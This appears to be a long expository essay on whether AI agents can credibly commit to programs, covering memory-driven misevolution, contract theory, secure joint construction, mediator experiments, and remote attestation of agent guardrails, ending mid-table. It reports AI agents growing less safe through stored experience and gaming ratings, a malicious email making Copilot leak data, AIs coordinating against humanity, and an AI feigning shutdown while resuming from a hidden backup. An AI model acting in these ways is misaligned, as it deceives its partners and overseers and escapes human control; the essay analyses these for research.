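An agent's memory can change its behavior even when the underlying model stays the same. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested an agent on requests for harmful code, first without memory and then with strategies distilled from its earlier work. The agent became less safe as it accumulated experience. Agents also learned to pursue good ratings in ways nobody had asked for. In the paper's example, a customer service agent offers refunds to people who haven't requested one. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven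 Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) likewise keeps the language model fixed in its experiments, so all change comes from past experience stored in an external memory. A buyer who verified every weight of such a model before and after the memory changed would find the two copies identical, even if the agent now behaved differently. The buyer therefore has to inspect the memory as well and make sure it doesn't change, or insist that a frozen copy of the agent makes the decision.

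### A promise not to change

A principal might try to reassure the counterpart by writing the promise into the program:

```
never change this program
if the opponent's text is identical to mine: cooperate
otherwise: defect
```

The first line is currently only a comment, so it doesn't make the computer do anything. It could instead be an instruction that makes the agent refuse to edit its own file, but the principal could still stop the program, delete it and start DefectBot, which has no such instruction. A program that checks itself for changes and shuts down if it finds any has the same weakness, because deleting the program also deletes the check.

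The rule therefore has to be part of whatever executes the code. An operating system can refuse to overwrite the file, or a hosting company can lock it until the deal closes. In Tennenholtz's model, the computer that receives the programs enforces the rule implicitly, since it runs only the files it received. It also matters who controls the executing system, because a principal who administers the server can turn write protection off as easily as they turned it on. Locking the file does not cover successors or memory, so the rule has to cover those separately.

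### How much risk is acceptable?

No lock is perfect, so a counterpart may have to accept some chance that the program will change. Suppose player 2 is deciding whether to lock in a program that cooperates with player 1. With probability *c*, someone will replace player 1's program with DefectBot after the inspection. Player 2 then gets 0, and otherwise 3, for an average of 3(1 − *c*). Without the deal, both players defect and player 2 gets 1. The deal is worth accepting if

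3(1 − *c*) ≥ 1,

so *c* can be at most 2/3.

This tolerance is high because player 2 has only 1 to lose and 2 to gain. Alice, who must be at least 80% sure of Bobble's AI to trust it, can accept a risk of at most 20%. In general, the highest acceptable risk is (*R* − *P*)/(*R* − *S*), where *R* is the payoff from mutual cooperation, *P* the payoff from mutual defection and *S* the payoff from cooperating with a defector.

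The formula doesn't determine *c*. If player 1 is free to switch and cares only about the payoffs, *c* is 1, and player 2 should refuse. A smaller *c* makes sense if a lock usually holds, or if player 2 thinks some principals would leave the program alone. Player 1 profits from any weakness in the lock, since its average payoff is 3(1 − *c*) + 5*c*, or 3 + 2*c*. When *c* is 2/3, player 1 averages about 4.33, while player 2 gets no more than without the deal. Player 1 therefore has no reason to pay for a better lock unless player 2 would otherwise walk away.

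If both programs carry the same risk and the replacements are independent, each player averages 3 − *c* − *c*². This is above 1 for every *c* below 1, so the deal is always worth accepting. Each player's gains when their own program is switched partly offset their losses when the other player's is.

*c* also grows with time. If the chance of a replacement is 1% in each hour, *c* passes 20% after about 22 hours and two thirds after about 110. Alice should therefore not rely on the AI more than about 22 hours after inspecting it unless she can check it again, ideally through a fresh attestation at the time of action.

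### Contracts as programs

Economists have studied a similar case, in which a principal hires someone to act as their agent. The contract is like a program, because it determines which actions are worthwhile for the agent, and a rival who reads it can predict what the agent will do. Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1960 that a principal can gain by using an agent to commit to a course of action. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes an agent with an "irreversible instruction" to play a certain strategy as a device that commits the principal to it. Much of the later research is about what happens if rivals can't see the instruction, or if the principal can reverse it.

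Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, considered contracts that rivals can't observe. Hiring agents then leaves the game's Nash equilibrium outcomes unchanged if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and if principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Changing a hidden contract, like changing a hidden program, affects only the behaviour of the principal's own agent. The Prisoner's Dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, so the hired agents would defect, just as their principals would.

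Katz thought these conditions would typically not hold. Contract terms that share risk or make the agent work harder can commit the agent as a side effect.

In some games, a rival can also learn something from the mere fact that a principal has hired an agent. A bargaining game from Gerratana and Koçkesen (2008), in *Delegation with Incomplete and Renegotiable Contracts*, illustrates this. A proposer makes an offer, which a responder accepts or refuses. The proposer's payoff comes first:

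| | Responder accepts | Responder refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Low offer | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Generous offer | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

A responder who receives a low offer gets 1 by accepting it and 0 by refusing, so they do better to accept. The proposer knows this and makes the low offer. The responder would get 2 if they could commit to refusing low offers, for example by hiring an agent who earns a fee only for refusing a low offer or accepting a generous one. If the proposer can read this contract and nobody can change it, the proposer makes the generous offer.

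Suppose the proposer sees that the responder has hired someone but can't read the contract. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, argue that this can be enough. The responder could accept low offers without paying an agent, so the proposer can infer that the agent was hired to refuse them. But Koçkesen and Ok assume that nobody renegotiates the contract after the game starts, and limit their conclusion to cases where renegotiation is costly or restricted.

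### Secret renegotiation

If the responder and the agent can freely renegotiate, the proposer can ignore the contract even after reading it. Suppose the proposer makes a low offer. The contract requires the agent to refuse, which would leave the responder with nothing from the game, but if the agent accepts, the responder and the agent have 1 to share. Both therefore gain by agreeing on a new contract under which the agent accepts. The proposer expects this, so it makes the low offer and gets 2, even though the original contract was genuine when the proposer read it.

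The commitment can survive if the responder sees less than the agent does. Gerratana and Koçkesen credit Katz with first showing this for the bargaining game. They suppose that the responder sees whether the agent accepts but not which offer the proposer made. The agent keeps the responder's payoff from the game and owes the responder 2 for accepting or 0.5 for refusing. The agent breaks even by accepting a generous offer. With a low offer, the agent would lose 1 by accepting but only 0.5 by refusing, so it refuses.

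After a low offer, the responder and the agent would both still gain from a new contract that let the agent accept and pay only 0.75. The responder would get 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the agent would earn 0.25 instead of losing 0.5. But the agent would want the same change after a generous offer, because it would raise the agent's profit from 0 to 1.25, and the responder can't tell which offer was made. In the equilibrium that Gerratana and Koçkesen describe, the responder suspects that the offer was generous and insists on the original payment of 2. The contract stays in place, so the proposer makes the generous offer.

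Hiding the first move from the principal doesn't always help. In another of their examples, two people want to meet at one of two places. If they meet at the first mover's favourite place, the first mover gets 2 and the second mover gets 1. Meeting at the other place reverses these payoffs, and if they fail to meet, both get nothing. The second mover hires an agent who owes 2 for going to the second mover's favourite place and at least 3 for going to the other.

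Suppose the first mover goes to their own favourite place regardless. The agent now loses 2 by following the contract, so it offers to pay a flat 2.5 for either choice. The second mover accepts, because 2.5 is better than 2 whatever the first mover has done. The agent then joins the first mover and loses only 1.5. In the bargaining game, the agent could not make an offer that was better for the responder in both cases.

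Gerratana and Koçkesen mention that renegotiable contracts can also commit when the principal or the agent has private information that affects the payoffs, or when the two can't compensate each other with money. The model in Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995), *Competing Vertical Structures*, is even closer to a program that changes after inspection, because principals announce contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret. Whether the announcement has any effect depends partly on how each agent's best action changes with the other's, and partly on how an opponent's actions affect the principal directly.

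These results are less encouraging for software. The agents in the economic models are people who have to consent to a new contract, but a company that runs its own program needs nobody's consent to replace it. The company also often sees everything the program sees, which removes the suspicion that kept the bargaining contract in place.

*Commitments with Third Parties* gives a condition that applies more directly to programs. A principal gains from a commitment of this kind only if they can cut off further communication with their agent, or cut the agent off from the opponent. Otherwise all three can renegotiate after signing the contract, and the principal does no better than without an agent. For a program, cutting off communication means running it somewhere the principal can't reach until it has acted.

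A principal could also choose a commitment that they will not later want to undo. *Commitment without reputation* (Gerratana and Kockesen, 2015) finds that when rivals can observe the contract, the player who moves second can get the best payoff available from such commitments. These commitments can help in bargaining, but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a principal whose program is about to cooperate always gains by switching to DefectBot.

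Letting one player move first doesn't change this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that once a buyer has paid in advance, the seller gains by keeping the goods, so the only Nash equilibrium still leads to mutual defection. Hidden contracts can't help either, because in Gerratana and Koçkesen's 2008 model they can only produce outcomes that were already Nash equilibria of the original game.

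### Would an agent want to stay the same?

An agent that can change may still prefer not to, for instance because it wants to protect its goals. If it evaluates its options by its current goals, it will usually avoid adopting different ones, because it would then stop pursuing what it now wants. However, this protects a counterpart only if cooperation is one of those goals. A seller's agent that wants to earn as much as possible can install DefectBot for a single deal and reinstall its old program afterwards, earning more without changing its goals.

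An agent may also find it hard to trust a successor. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013 in what they called "tiling" agents, which create similar or better versions of themselves that then do the same. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the basic problem as how the original agent can trust its successors to keep similar goals.

Suppose an agent that acts only if it can prove the action safe wants to hand over to a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. To approve the successor in advance, the agent has to show that whatever these axioms prove safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, which also allows two FairBots to cooperate, if the axioms prove "if this action is provably safe, then it is safe", they also prove that the action is safe. The agent could therefore approve every possible action of its successor in this way only if its axioms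 proved every action safe, including dangerous ones. The agent can avoid this problem, called the Löbian obstacle, by giving its successor weaker axioms, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

An agent that demanded such proofs might well leave its code alone, but its counterpart shouldn't rely on this. The obstacle concerns successors that reason as powerfully as the original agent. It doesn't prevent a switch to DefectBot, which doesn't reason at all and which anyone can prove will defect. The principal can also replace the program without asking the agent, and may not demand a proof. Self-evolving agents already update themselves from experience without proving anything about the result.

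### Dispositions to keep commitments

Some philosophers argue that a rational agent would keep its commitment even if it could break it. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gauthier (2015) describes the dilemma as a case where two people who each maximise their own payoff get less than if neither had done so. His 1986 book *Morals by Agreement* proposed that people become "constrained maximisers", who cooperate with others they expect to cooperate, even when defecting would earn them more. If people can recognise one another's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 each, while someone who always maximises gets 1, because nobody cooperates with them. Gauthier argued that if it is rational to have this disposition, it is also rational to act on it. An agent that did so would still cooperate after passing the inspection.

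Edward McClennen defended a related idea called resolute choice. He argued that an agent can rationally carry out a plan it had good reason to adopt, even if it would now calculate that abandoning the plan is better.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, leads to a similar conclusion by a different route. An agent that follows it chooses as if it were deciding what its decision procedure outputs wherever anyone computes it, including in an inspector's prediction. Suppose an inspector reads the whole procedure and works out whether the agent will switch programs after passing. If the procedure outputs "switch", the inspector predicts this and the agent fails. The agent does better with "don't switch", so it chooses that and still doesn't switch after the inspection.

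The answer depends on what the inspector examined. If the inspector only compared the agent's text with CliqueBot's, the result didn't depend on whether the agent would later switch, so functional decision theory gives the agent no reason to avoid switching. If the principal can replace the program, the principal's decision procedure also matters, and the inspector can't read it.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, argues against inferring that an action is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. Suppose you and I are on a desert island and can see each other's dispositions. You try to enslave me by threatening to set off a bomb, so I train myself to ignore threats, which I can reasonably expect to be best for me. In a momentary lapse, you threaten to blow us both up unless I give you a coconut. On the view Parfit rejects, it would be rational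 for me to ignore this threat even though I know I will die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is easier to defend than ignoring the bomb. A player who keeps the commitment gets 3, which is less than the 5 from breaking it but more than the 1 they would have got without committing. In Parfit's example, if I act on the disposition, I lose my life to save a coconut. An agent that can never change its mind runs a similar risk, especially if two agents lock in incompatible demands at once.

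Franssen (1994) raises a different problem in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. Gauthier treats the choice of a disposition as strategic, but his argument may work only for a single actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. If the other players are rational, they are also choosing their dispositions, and each has to consider what the others will choose.

### Binmore's objection

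Gauthier's argument also requires that people can see one another's dispositions, at least sometimes. Binmore (2006), in *Why do people cooperate?*, rejects this and writes that game theorists call the idea the "Transparent Disposition Fallacy". He traces it through Gauthier and the economist Robert Frank to Charles Darwin, who considered whether involuntary facial expressions reliably reveal people's intentions and concluded that they don't. Binmore adds that newspapers are full of successful deceit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, someone who looks like a constrained maximiser but isn't one gets 5, so people have a clear reason to learn to look like one.

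The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also asks why, even if intentions are perfectly visible, anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when the player would gain by ignoring it. In reply, it turns to the philosopher Peter Danielson, who asks how to design agents that play well rather than how a person should play. Danielson's agents are computer programs that can let other programs read and execute them. An agent's strategy is a fixed algorithm that defines what kind of player it is, so the agent has no separate intention to abandon when the time comes. The entry suggests that transparent agents may do better if they can form "irrevocable 'action protocols'" than if they always follow the intentions they have at the moment of action.

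This answers Binmore well when someone can verify the running code. Unlike a person, who can control their face, a program can't change what an inspector finds in a true copy of its text. The reply to the second difficulty is weaker because it assumes that the protocol is irrevocable, and being able to read a program doesn't prevent anyone from changing it. Danielson's designer could write a transparent cooperator, let everyone inspect it, and then replace it on the server.

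## Can two agents build something that both can trust?

A principal who controls a server can always replace the program that others inspected. Two agents might avoid this problem by building a new agent together and handing it their resources, so that neither has to prove what it already is. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared two such AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the merged company then has to keep its managers and staff working in its owners' interests.

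Dai thought that AIs could avoid this last drawback by merging. They would create a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, and transfer all their information and assets to it. Each would only need to check the new AI as it was built, which Dai considered much easier than verifying what code an existing AI runs. This is plausible, because both sides can watch the whole construction and agree on a design simple enough to check, whereas an existing AI runs on hardware that its owner may have tampered with before the inspection. In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai expected AIs to coordinate much more easily than humans can, partly by merging.

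### Rebuilding an agent under supervision

Dai developed the idea in the comments on *Freaky Fairness*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, who tried to show that programs that read each other's code can reach a fair and efficient outcome in any game where the players can pay each other. A reader later found a mistake, and the corrected result is much narrower, but the argument about merging doesn't depend on that result.

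Dai argued that an agent needs the same technology to prove its code to another agent as to merge with it. Suppose A wants to prove to B that it runs a certain program. B can't trust anything A's existing hardware reports, so A builds a new machine while B watches, loads the program, and transfers its resources to the machine. Without the transfer, the old A could keep acting as before, and the new machine would control nothing. To merge, the two agents follow the same steps, except that they choose the program together and B also transfers its resources. Dai called the technique "secure joint construction".

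cousin_it wasn't satisfied with this description and asked for a model that someone could program in Python. Dai replied with a game built around an imaginary construction service:

1. Each player sends the service a string.
2. The service builds one machine for each distinct string and uses the string as the machine's program.
3. Each player decides whether to transfer their resources to the machine, which then makes all of that player's moves.
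4. The machines, and any players who kept their moves, play the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Suppose both players send this program:

```
if both players have transferred to this machine: cooperate for both
otherwise: defect
```

The service receives two identical strings and builds one machine. Each player now has three options, with these payoffs (player 1's first):

| | Player 2 transfers | Player 2 keeps the move and cooperates | Player 2 keeps the move and defects |
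|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 transfers | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Player 1 keeps the move and cooperates | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player 1 keeps the move and defects | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets at least as much by transferring as by doing anything else, whatever player 2 does, and gets more if player 2 also transfers. The order of the transfers doesn't matter. If player 1 goes first and player 2 then refuses, the machine defects on player 1's behalf, as player 1 would have done without it.

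A player can also depart from the plan earlier, by sending a different string. The service then builds two machines. Player 2's machine controls only player 2's move, so it defects, and player 1 gets at most 1. Sending the agreed program and transferring is therefore an equilibrium. Refusing to transfer and defecting is also an equilibrium, because a player who transfers alone still gets 1.

The rules of this game guarantee two things that a player would otherwise have to find out about a disclosed program. The submitted text matches the running program, because the service builds the machine from that text. Players who have transferred their moves also can't bypass the machine, because they have no moves left.

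As with CliqueBot, the players still have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and the model doesn't cover how they bargain over it. The joint machine can settle some disagreements by chance, though. Pat, who prefers boxing, and Chris, who prefers opera, could each send it a 0 or a 1 without seeing the other's choice. The machine books boxing if the numbers match and opera if they differ. If Chris picks at random, the odds are even whatever Pat sends, so Chris doesn't have to trust Pat or anyone else to toss a fair coin.

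### Language models that design their own mediator

Game theorists had already studied a similar device. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) describe a mediator, a reliable entity that offers to play on the agents' behalf and follows a rule fixed in advance. It can't force anyone to accept, and agents who decline play for themselves. In Dai's game, the players also write the mediator's rule.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can do this. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player proposed a mediator, the players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 0.07 without a mechanism and 0.70 with mediators. In a simulated population where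 the more successful models spread, the score with mediators rose to 1.00.

Most of the proposed mediators were sound. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and a trust game, delegating to them was an equilibrium 80–89% of the time. The weaker models had more trouble using the mediators. GPT-4o, released in 2024, averaged 0.24. In its stated reasoning, it sometimes recognised delegating as the best choice but randomised anyway to stay unpredictable. The four stronger models averaged 0.76 to 0.87, and more capable models have since replaced them.

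The experiment therefore suggests that current AI agents could design and use a joint machine if they had one. It doesn't test whether they could build one that deserves their trust, because the researchers' software carried out every mediator's rule.

### Sending a negotiator

In a 2023 debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky and George Hotz, an American hacker and entrepreneur, discussed whether AIs could trust each other. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligent AIs could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The next day, Hotz wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023) that he was 99% sure this was impossible for two complex systems with limited time. He expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices" that can't prove things about each other the way FairBot does. He also wrote that source code was the last thing he would give to someone he was negotiating with.

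The answer matters for AI safety as well as game theory. In *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, Hotz argued that humans might be able to play several misaligned AIs off against each other if the AIs can't coordinate.

In a LessWrong discussion after the debate, one commenter suggested that the AIs could stay secret and inscrutable if each wrote a separate, simple program to negotiate for it. The two programs would read each other in a closed arena that revealed only the verdict. The AIs would have reason to send programs that are easy to understand and faithfully pursue their interests. Humans could use the same method, although nobody can read their source code.

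This answers both of Hotz's objections, though a verdict can still reveal something about the other side's program. Suppose a seller's program will accept no less than 60, a buyer's will pay no more than 80, and the arena sets the price halfway between. When the seller sees a price of 70, they can work out that the buyer's limit is 80. Asking the arena only whether both sides accept a price of 70 would reveal less.

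### Why would anyone honour the verdict?

Another commenter objected that each AI would send a negotiator that didn't know the AI's true goals, extract as many concessions as possible, and defect later. With no neutral party to punish this, ten AIs might unite against humanity, then nine would turn on the tenth, and so on. The AIs could also lie about which code they run, and a comment on *Summary of and thoughts on the Hotz Yudkowsky debate* called this the crux.

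The defender of negotiators replied that secrecy and inscrutability stop being problems once both sides respect the verdict. The defender treated whether they will respect it as a separate question, and argued that everyone gains from coordination and so has reason to share the information it requires. An AI that lies about whether it will honour a verdict only moves the conflict up a level, where the AIs could again gain by coordinating.

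In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this reply shows why players would want binding verdicts, but it doesn't make them binding. If the arena's verdict is that both players should cooperate, each still earns more by defecting. A prior agreement to honour all verdicts would fail for the same reason.

Each player gains 2 when mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection, so each would give up as much as 2 to get a mechanism that binds them both. If such a mechanism is feasible, the players have a strong reason to build it. The objector accepted that suitable hardware could make the scheme work, but doubted that rebellious AIs would have such hardware.

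### Putting the stakes inside

Two parties don't have to trust each other to carry out a decision if the program that makes it already holds what they are exchanging. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an inventor who needs an investor. The investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but could then use it without paying. The paper proposes that each side send an AI agent into a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that even the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or alter. The inventor puts in the idea and the investor puts in a budget. If both agents accept a price, the program releases the idea to the investor and the money to the inventor, and otherwise it deletes everything.

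Suppose an invention is worth 100 with the investor's help and 40 without it. Outside the sealed environment, the inventor reveals nothing and earns 40, while the investor earns nothing. Inside it, Stephenson and colleagues' bargaining rule gives the inventor 40 plus half of the remaining 60, so the investor pays 70 and keeps 30.

No seal is perfect, so they also calculate how valuable a secret it can protect. The parties can split the secret among several hardware providers so that thieves need a certain number of the pieces. Suppose each break-in has a 50% chance of detection, independently of the others, and a provider caught stealing pays a penalty *C*. If one provider holds the whole secret, stealing it is unprofitable if it is worth no more than *C*. If three have to collude, they escape detection only one time in eight and must share the proceeds, so the limit rises to 21*C*. An inventor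 with a more valuable idea can reveal only part of it.

The agents also have to recognise when they are in a safe place. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten language models to act as an inventor's agent, and had another model score each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed. The average score was 0.30 when the prompt said the environment wasn't sealed and 0.45 when it said it was. The average barely changed, to 0.47, when a simulated hardware check confirmed the claim, but fell to 0.09 when the check failed.

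All ten models became more cautious after a failed check, but three also revealed less after a successful one. Most of the increase in disclosure came from an unsupported sentence in the prompt, which a dishonest investor could write as easily as an honest one. A principal could avoid relying on the model's judgement by having a few lines of ordinary code run the check and start the negotiator only if the check passes.

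### Copying and inspecting

Sealed processors come from a manufacturer, whom both sides have to trust. Dai noticed a similar difficulty in 2008. Minds that can't merge might instead all agree to adopt the same goals, with a trusted third party to verify that they did. But if this continued until only two groups were left, it is unclear who the third party would be.

The two sides might be able to build a third party that both trust. In a protocol that came up in the dispute over the Hotz debate, Alice supplies a machine that can copy itself. It makes two copies, and Bob chooses one at random, takes it apart and inspects it. The other copy makes the next pair, and the process repeats. The machine that remains at the end becomes the third party. It holds secret keys that let both sides recognise its messages, and it destroys the keys if anyone tampers with it.

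If Alice sabotages every copy, Bob finds the flaw at his first inspection. Her best chance is to have the machine make one clean copy and one sabotaged copy each time, and hope that Bob always picks the clean one to inspect. The sabotaged line survives each round with probability 1/2, and ten rounds with probability

(1/2)^10 = 1/1024, or about 0.1%.

Bob's confidence should then also depend on what he believed at the start. He can be about 99.9% sure that the last machine is sound if he thought Alice was as likely to cheat as not, and about 99.1% sure if he was 90% sure that she would cheat. Alice has little reason to cheat. If she gets 3 for honesty, 5 for undetected sabotage, and 1 for being caught, sabotage averages about 1.004 with ten rounds and 2 with only two.

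These figures assume that Bob can see any flaw in a machine he takes apart, including a dormant instruction to build something different in a later generation. Alice's best chance is still 1/1024 as long as his inspection finds at least half of all flaws. If it finds only 20%, her best strategy is to sabotage every copy, which gives her a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of surviving ten rounds. That assumes that each inspection is independent. A flaw that erases itself whenever an inspection begins would go undetected for any number of rounds. To prevent this, the protocol's designer suggests keeping the program in read-only memory, separating the part that computes from the part that builds, and cutting the power before the inspection.

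The calculation also assumes that a clean machine makes only faithful copies. Bob supplies the raw materials and could hide defects in them, so the machine has to inspect its own components or work despite faults. A side with much better technology may be able to plant something that the other can't detect. Nobody can yet build a general-purpose machine that copies itself from raw materials.

Governments have tried joint construction with a much simpler device. Hoibraten (2011) describes an "information barrier" that Britain and Norway developed for verifying nuclear warheads. An inspector needs to know whether an object passes certain tests, but the full measurements could reveal how to build a weapon, so the device takes the measurements and shows only pass or fail. The two countries agreed on a design, and each built a prototype from cheap, commercially available components. They kept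 the device as simple as possible so that both could trust it, and a principal would keep a negotiating program simple for the same reason.

### Resources held back

Even a flawless joint machine controls only what the parties hand over to it. The information barrier can test the object in front of it, but it can't detect a warhead that a party keeps elsewhere. Bob can't learn whether Alice has a second bank account by inspecting her machine, however many copies he examines. In the arena for negotiators, the principals hand over nothing, so they can still do whatever they like after the verdict.

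Open refusal is fairly easy to deal with. The machine can leave Bob in control of his assets until Alice has transferred hers, or both can transfer a little at a time, so that neither risks much at any step. Gradual transfer is harder with assets they can't divide, such as a licence or a promise from someone else.

Hidden reserves are more dangerous. Suppose player 1 appears to transfer everything but secretly keeps a way to defect after the joint machine has cooperated, and the attempt succeeds with probability *s*. If a failed attempt carries no penalty, player 1 averages 3 + 2*s*, which is better than honesty whenever *s* is above 0. If the machine can detect a failed attempt and reduce player 1's payoff to 1, then, as with an imperfect inspection, cheating is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than half the time. So a joint machine can tolerate some hidden reserves if it controls enough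 of both players' resources to punish a failed attempt.

Keeping the deal narrow also helps. Stephenson and colleagues' arena can hold the investor's entire payment, so it doesn't matter what else the investor owns. But the inventor still knows the idea after selling it and could sell it again to a competitor, so the investor can't rely on the arena alone for exclusive use.

A full merger is the most exposed to cheating, because each AI has to hand over everything it has, including information, which it can copy before the transfer. It can also copy itself, so it could shut down in front of its partner and resume from a backup the partner never knew about.

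## What can attestation prove about a running AI system?

Most principals won't rebuild their agents in front of a counterpart, let alone merge them. They can instead run an agent in a trusted execution environment, like the sealed one in which the inventor's and investor's agents bargain. Phones use these environments to protect fingerprint data and secret keys, and cloud companies rent them out as "confidential computing". The hardware can send a distant party a signed report of which program it has loaded, which is called remote attestation.

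If the report is reliable, disclosed code is no longer cheap talk. What the buyer can conclude depends on exactly what the hardware signs.

### How attestation works

Attestation relies on hashes. A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different hash, and for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe a procedure that works like this:

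1. The owner loads a program, and the hardware computes the program's hash, called its *measurement*.
2. The program receives an input and produces an output. It hashes the two together and passes this second hash to the hardware.
3. The hardware puts both hashes into a document and signs it with a secret key that the owner can't read. Certificates link this key to the company behind the platform, such as Amazon or Intel.
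4. The verifier checks the signature, computes the measurement of the published code, and compares it with the one in the document. The verifier then does the same with the hash of the input and output.

If the seller publishes CliqueBot but loads DefectBot, the hardware signs DefectBot's measurement, which doesn't match CliqueBot's. If the seller edits the document to insert the right measurement, the signature is no longer valid. If the seller runs CliqueBot but changes its answer from "defect" to "cooperate" before it reaches the buyer, the second hash doesn't match.

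The second hash is useful only if the verifier can read the published code and confirm that the program hashes its real input and output. The hardware signs whatever data the program supplies, so a program could supply the hash of an answer it never computed.

The seller could also run CliqueBot once, keep the signed document, and show it again after switching to DefectBot. A buyer can prevent this by including a new random number in the input, since no older document can contain that input's hash. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) calls this property freshness and lists it among nine security goals for AI agents.

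### A public wrapper around a private agent

Jin and colleagues apply attestation to agents that people use online but can't inspect. A developer may claim that an agent runs a guardrail, a filter that checks requests and answers for unsafe or false content. Users can't tell whether it does, and the developer may not want to publish the agent because its prompts are a trade secret.

Proof-of-Guardrail divides the software into a public wrapper and a private agent. The wrapper contains the guardrail and handles everything that enters or leaves the agent, including its calls to tools. The hardware measures the wrapper as it loads. The wrapper then loads the private agent, which the measurement doesn't cover. A user who checks the attestation document learns that the guardrail processed the answer, while the agent stays secret.

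Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and ran it as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. In their sample conversation, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and requests an attestation. The bot advises against it and provides a signed document containing the hash of its answer. The hash doesn't cover the question in this version, so a dishonest developer could present a genuine answer as the reply to a different question. The general design allows for hashing both the question and the answer.

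The researchers also tested three kinds of tampering. The verifier detected a changed line of guardrail code in 10 of 10 attempts, a changed byte in the signed document in 100 of 100, and a changed answer in 100 of 100. These results are expected from the mathematics of hashes and signatures, so the tests mainly confirm that the software makes the right comparisons. They don't measure how well the hardware resists attack.

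The protection slowed the agent by 34% on average. On one set of prompts, the time to generate a response rose from 2.05 to 2.83 seconds. Producing the attestation document took another tenth of a second, and checking it took about 5 milliseconds. The rented machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the $0.0104 for a small ordinary one, mainly because the guardrail's entire software environment has to fit in memory. The difference is about $130 a month, which a seller might be willing to pay to win one customer.

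Jin and colleagues warn against advertising a proof of execution as a proof of safety. In their tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe texts. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and search for harmful answers that it lets through. In their example, a financial news agent gives misleading advice and can still present a valid proof.

### What the signature leaves open

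The measurement covers only the wrapper, so the developer can replace the private agent between two messages without changing the measurement. If the private agent decides whether to cooperate and the wrapper only filters its language, attestation proves nothing about the decision. A seller who wants to prove cooperation has to put the relevant rule, such as CliqueBot's comparison, in the public part. The wrapper could also add a hash of the private agent to the signed data. Users still couldn't read the agent, but they could check whether it was the same one an auditor had examined.

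A private agent that can run commands might bypass the wrapper from inside the protected environment. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text prompts, which the computer doesn't execute as code.

Attestation doesn't cover outside services. In the paper's experiments, both Llama Guard and the agent's language model, GPT-5.1, ran outside the attested hardware. The hardware could therefore prove that the agent's wrapper was programmed to consult Llama Guard, but not that the outside company ran that model. The wrapper can check that it has reached the right company's server, but users have to decide whether to trust that company.

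An owner can reduce this dependence by moving more of the agent into the protected area. Forough and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100, a processor for AI, can extend that area to its own memory, which lets a large model run there. But an agent that searches the web or orders goods still relies on systems outside it. If the agent delegates work to other agents, each may run in a different protected environment, and the user needs evidence about each one. Forough and colleagues list this as an open problem and find no broadly established framework that protects a whole agent.

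An attestation for one answer doesn't show which program will produce the next one. To let others check later answers, the program can create a secret key inside the protected environment and put the matching public key in the signed document. If the program never reveals the secret key, a later message signed with it must come from the same running program. The owner can shut the program down and start DefectBot, but DefectBot won't have the key. A buyer who checks the program at noon can therefore require a message signed with that key at one o'clock.

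The key doesn't guarantee that the program will behave the same way, because new data can change what the same code does. In 2025, security researchers showed that a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. Attestation wouldn't have revealed a problem, since the email didn't alter the program.

The buyer has to trust whoever makes or runs the hardware. Jin and colleagues rely on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the signing keys, so Amazon could sign the measurement of a program that never ran. A small seller and a small buyer may both accept that risk, but a buyer dealing with Amazon itself should not. Song (2026) adds in *FlashProve-Next* that the buyer depends on the chip's firmware and on the chip not leaking secrets through side effects such as timing.

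Attestation is also vulnerable to physical attack. Someone with physical access to the machine may be able to reach secrets that software can't, and if they steal a signing key, they can sign false documents that look genuine. The seller often has this access, so a buyer is safer with a machine in the data centre of a company that has no stake in the deal.

### The alternatives

Other methods rely on something other than trust in a chip maker, and they differ in which of the four conditions they support and for how long.

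| Method | Condition it supports | For how long | What the buyer relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
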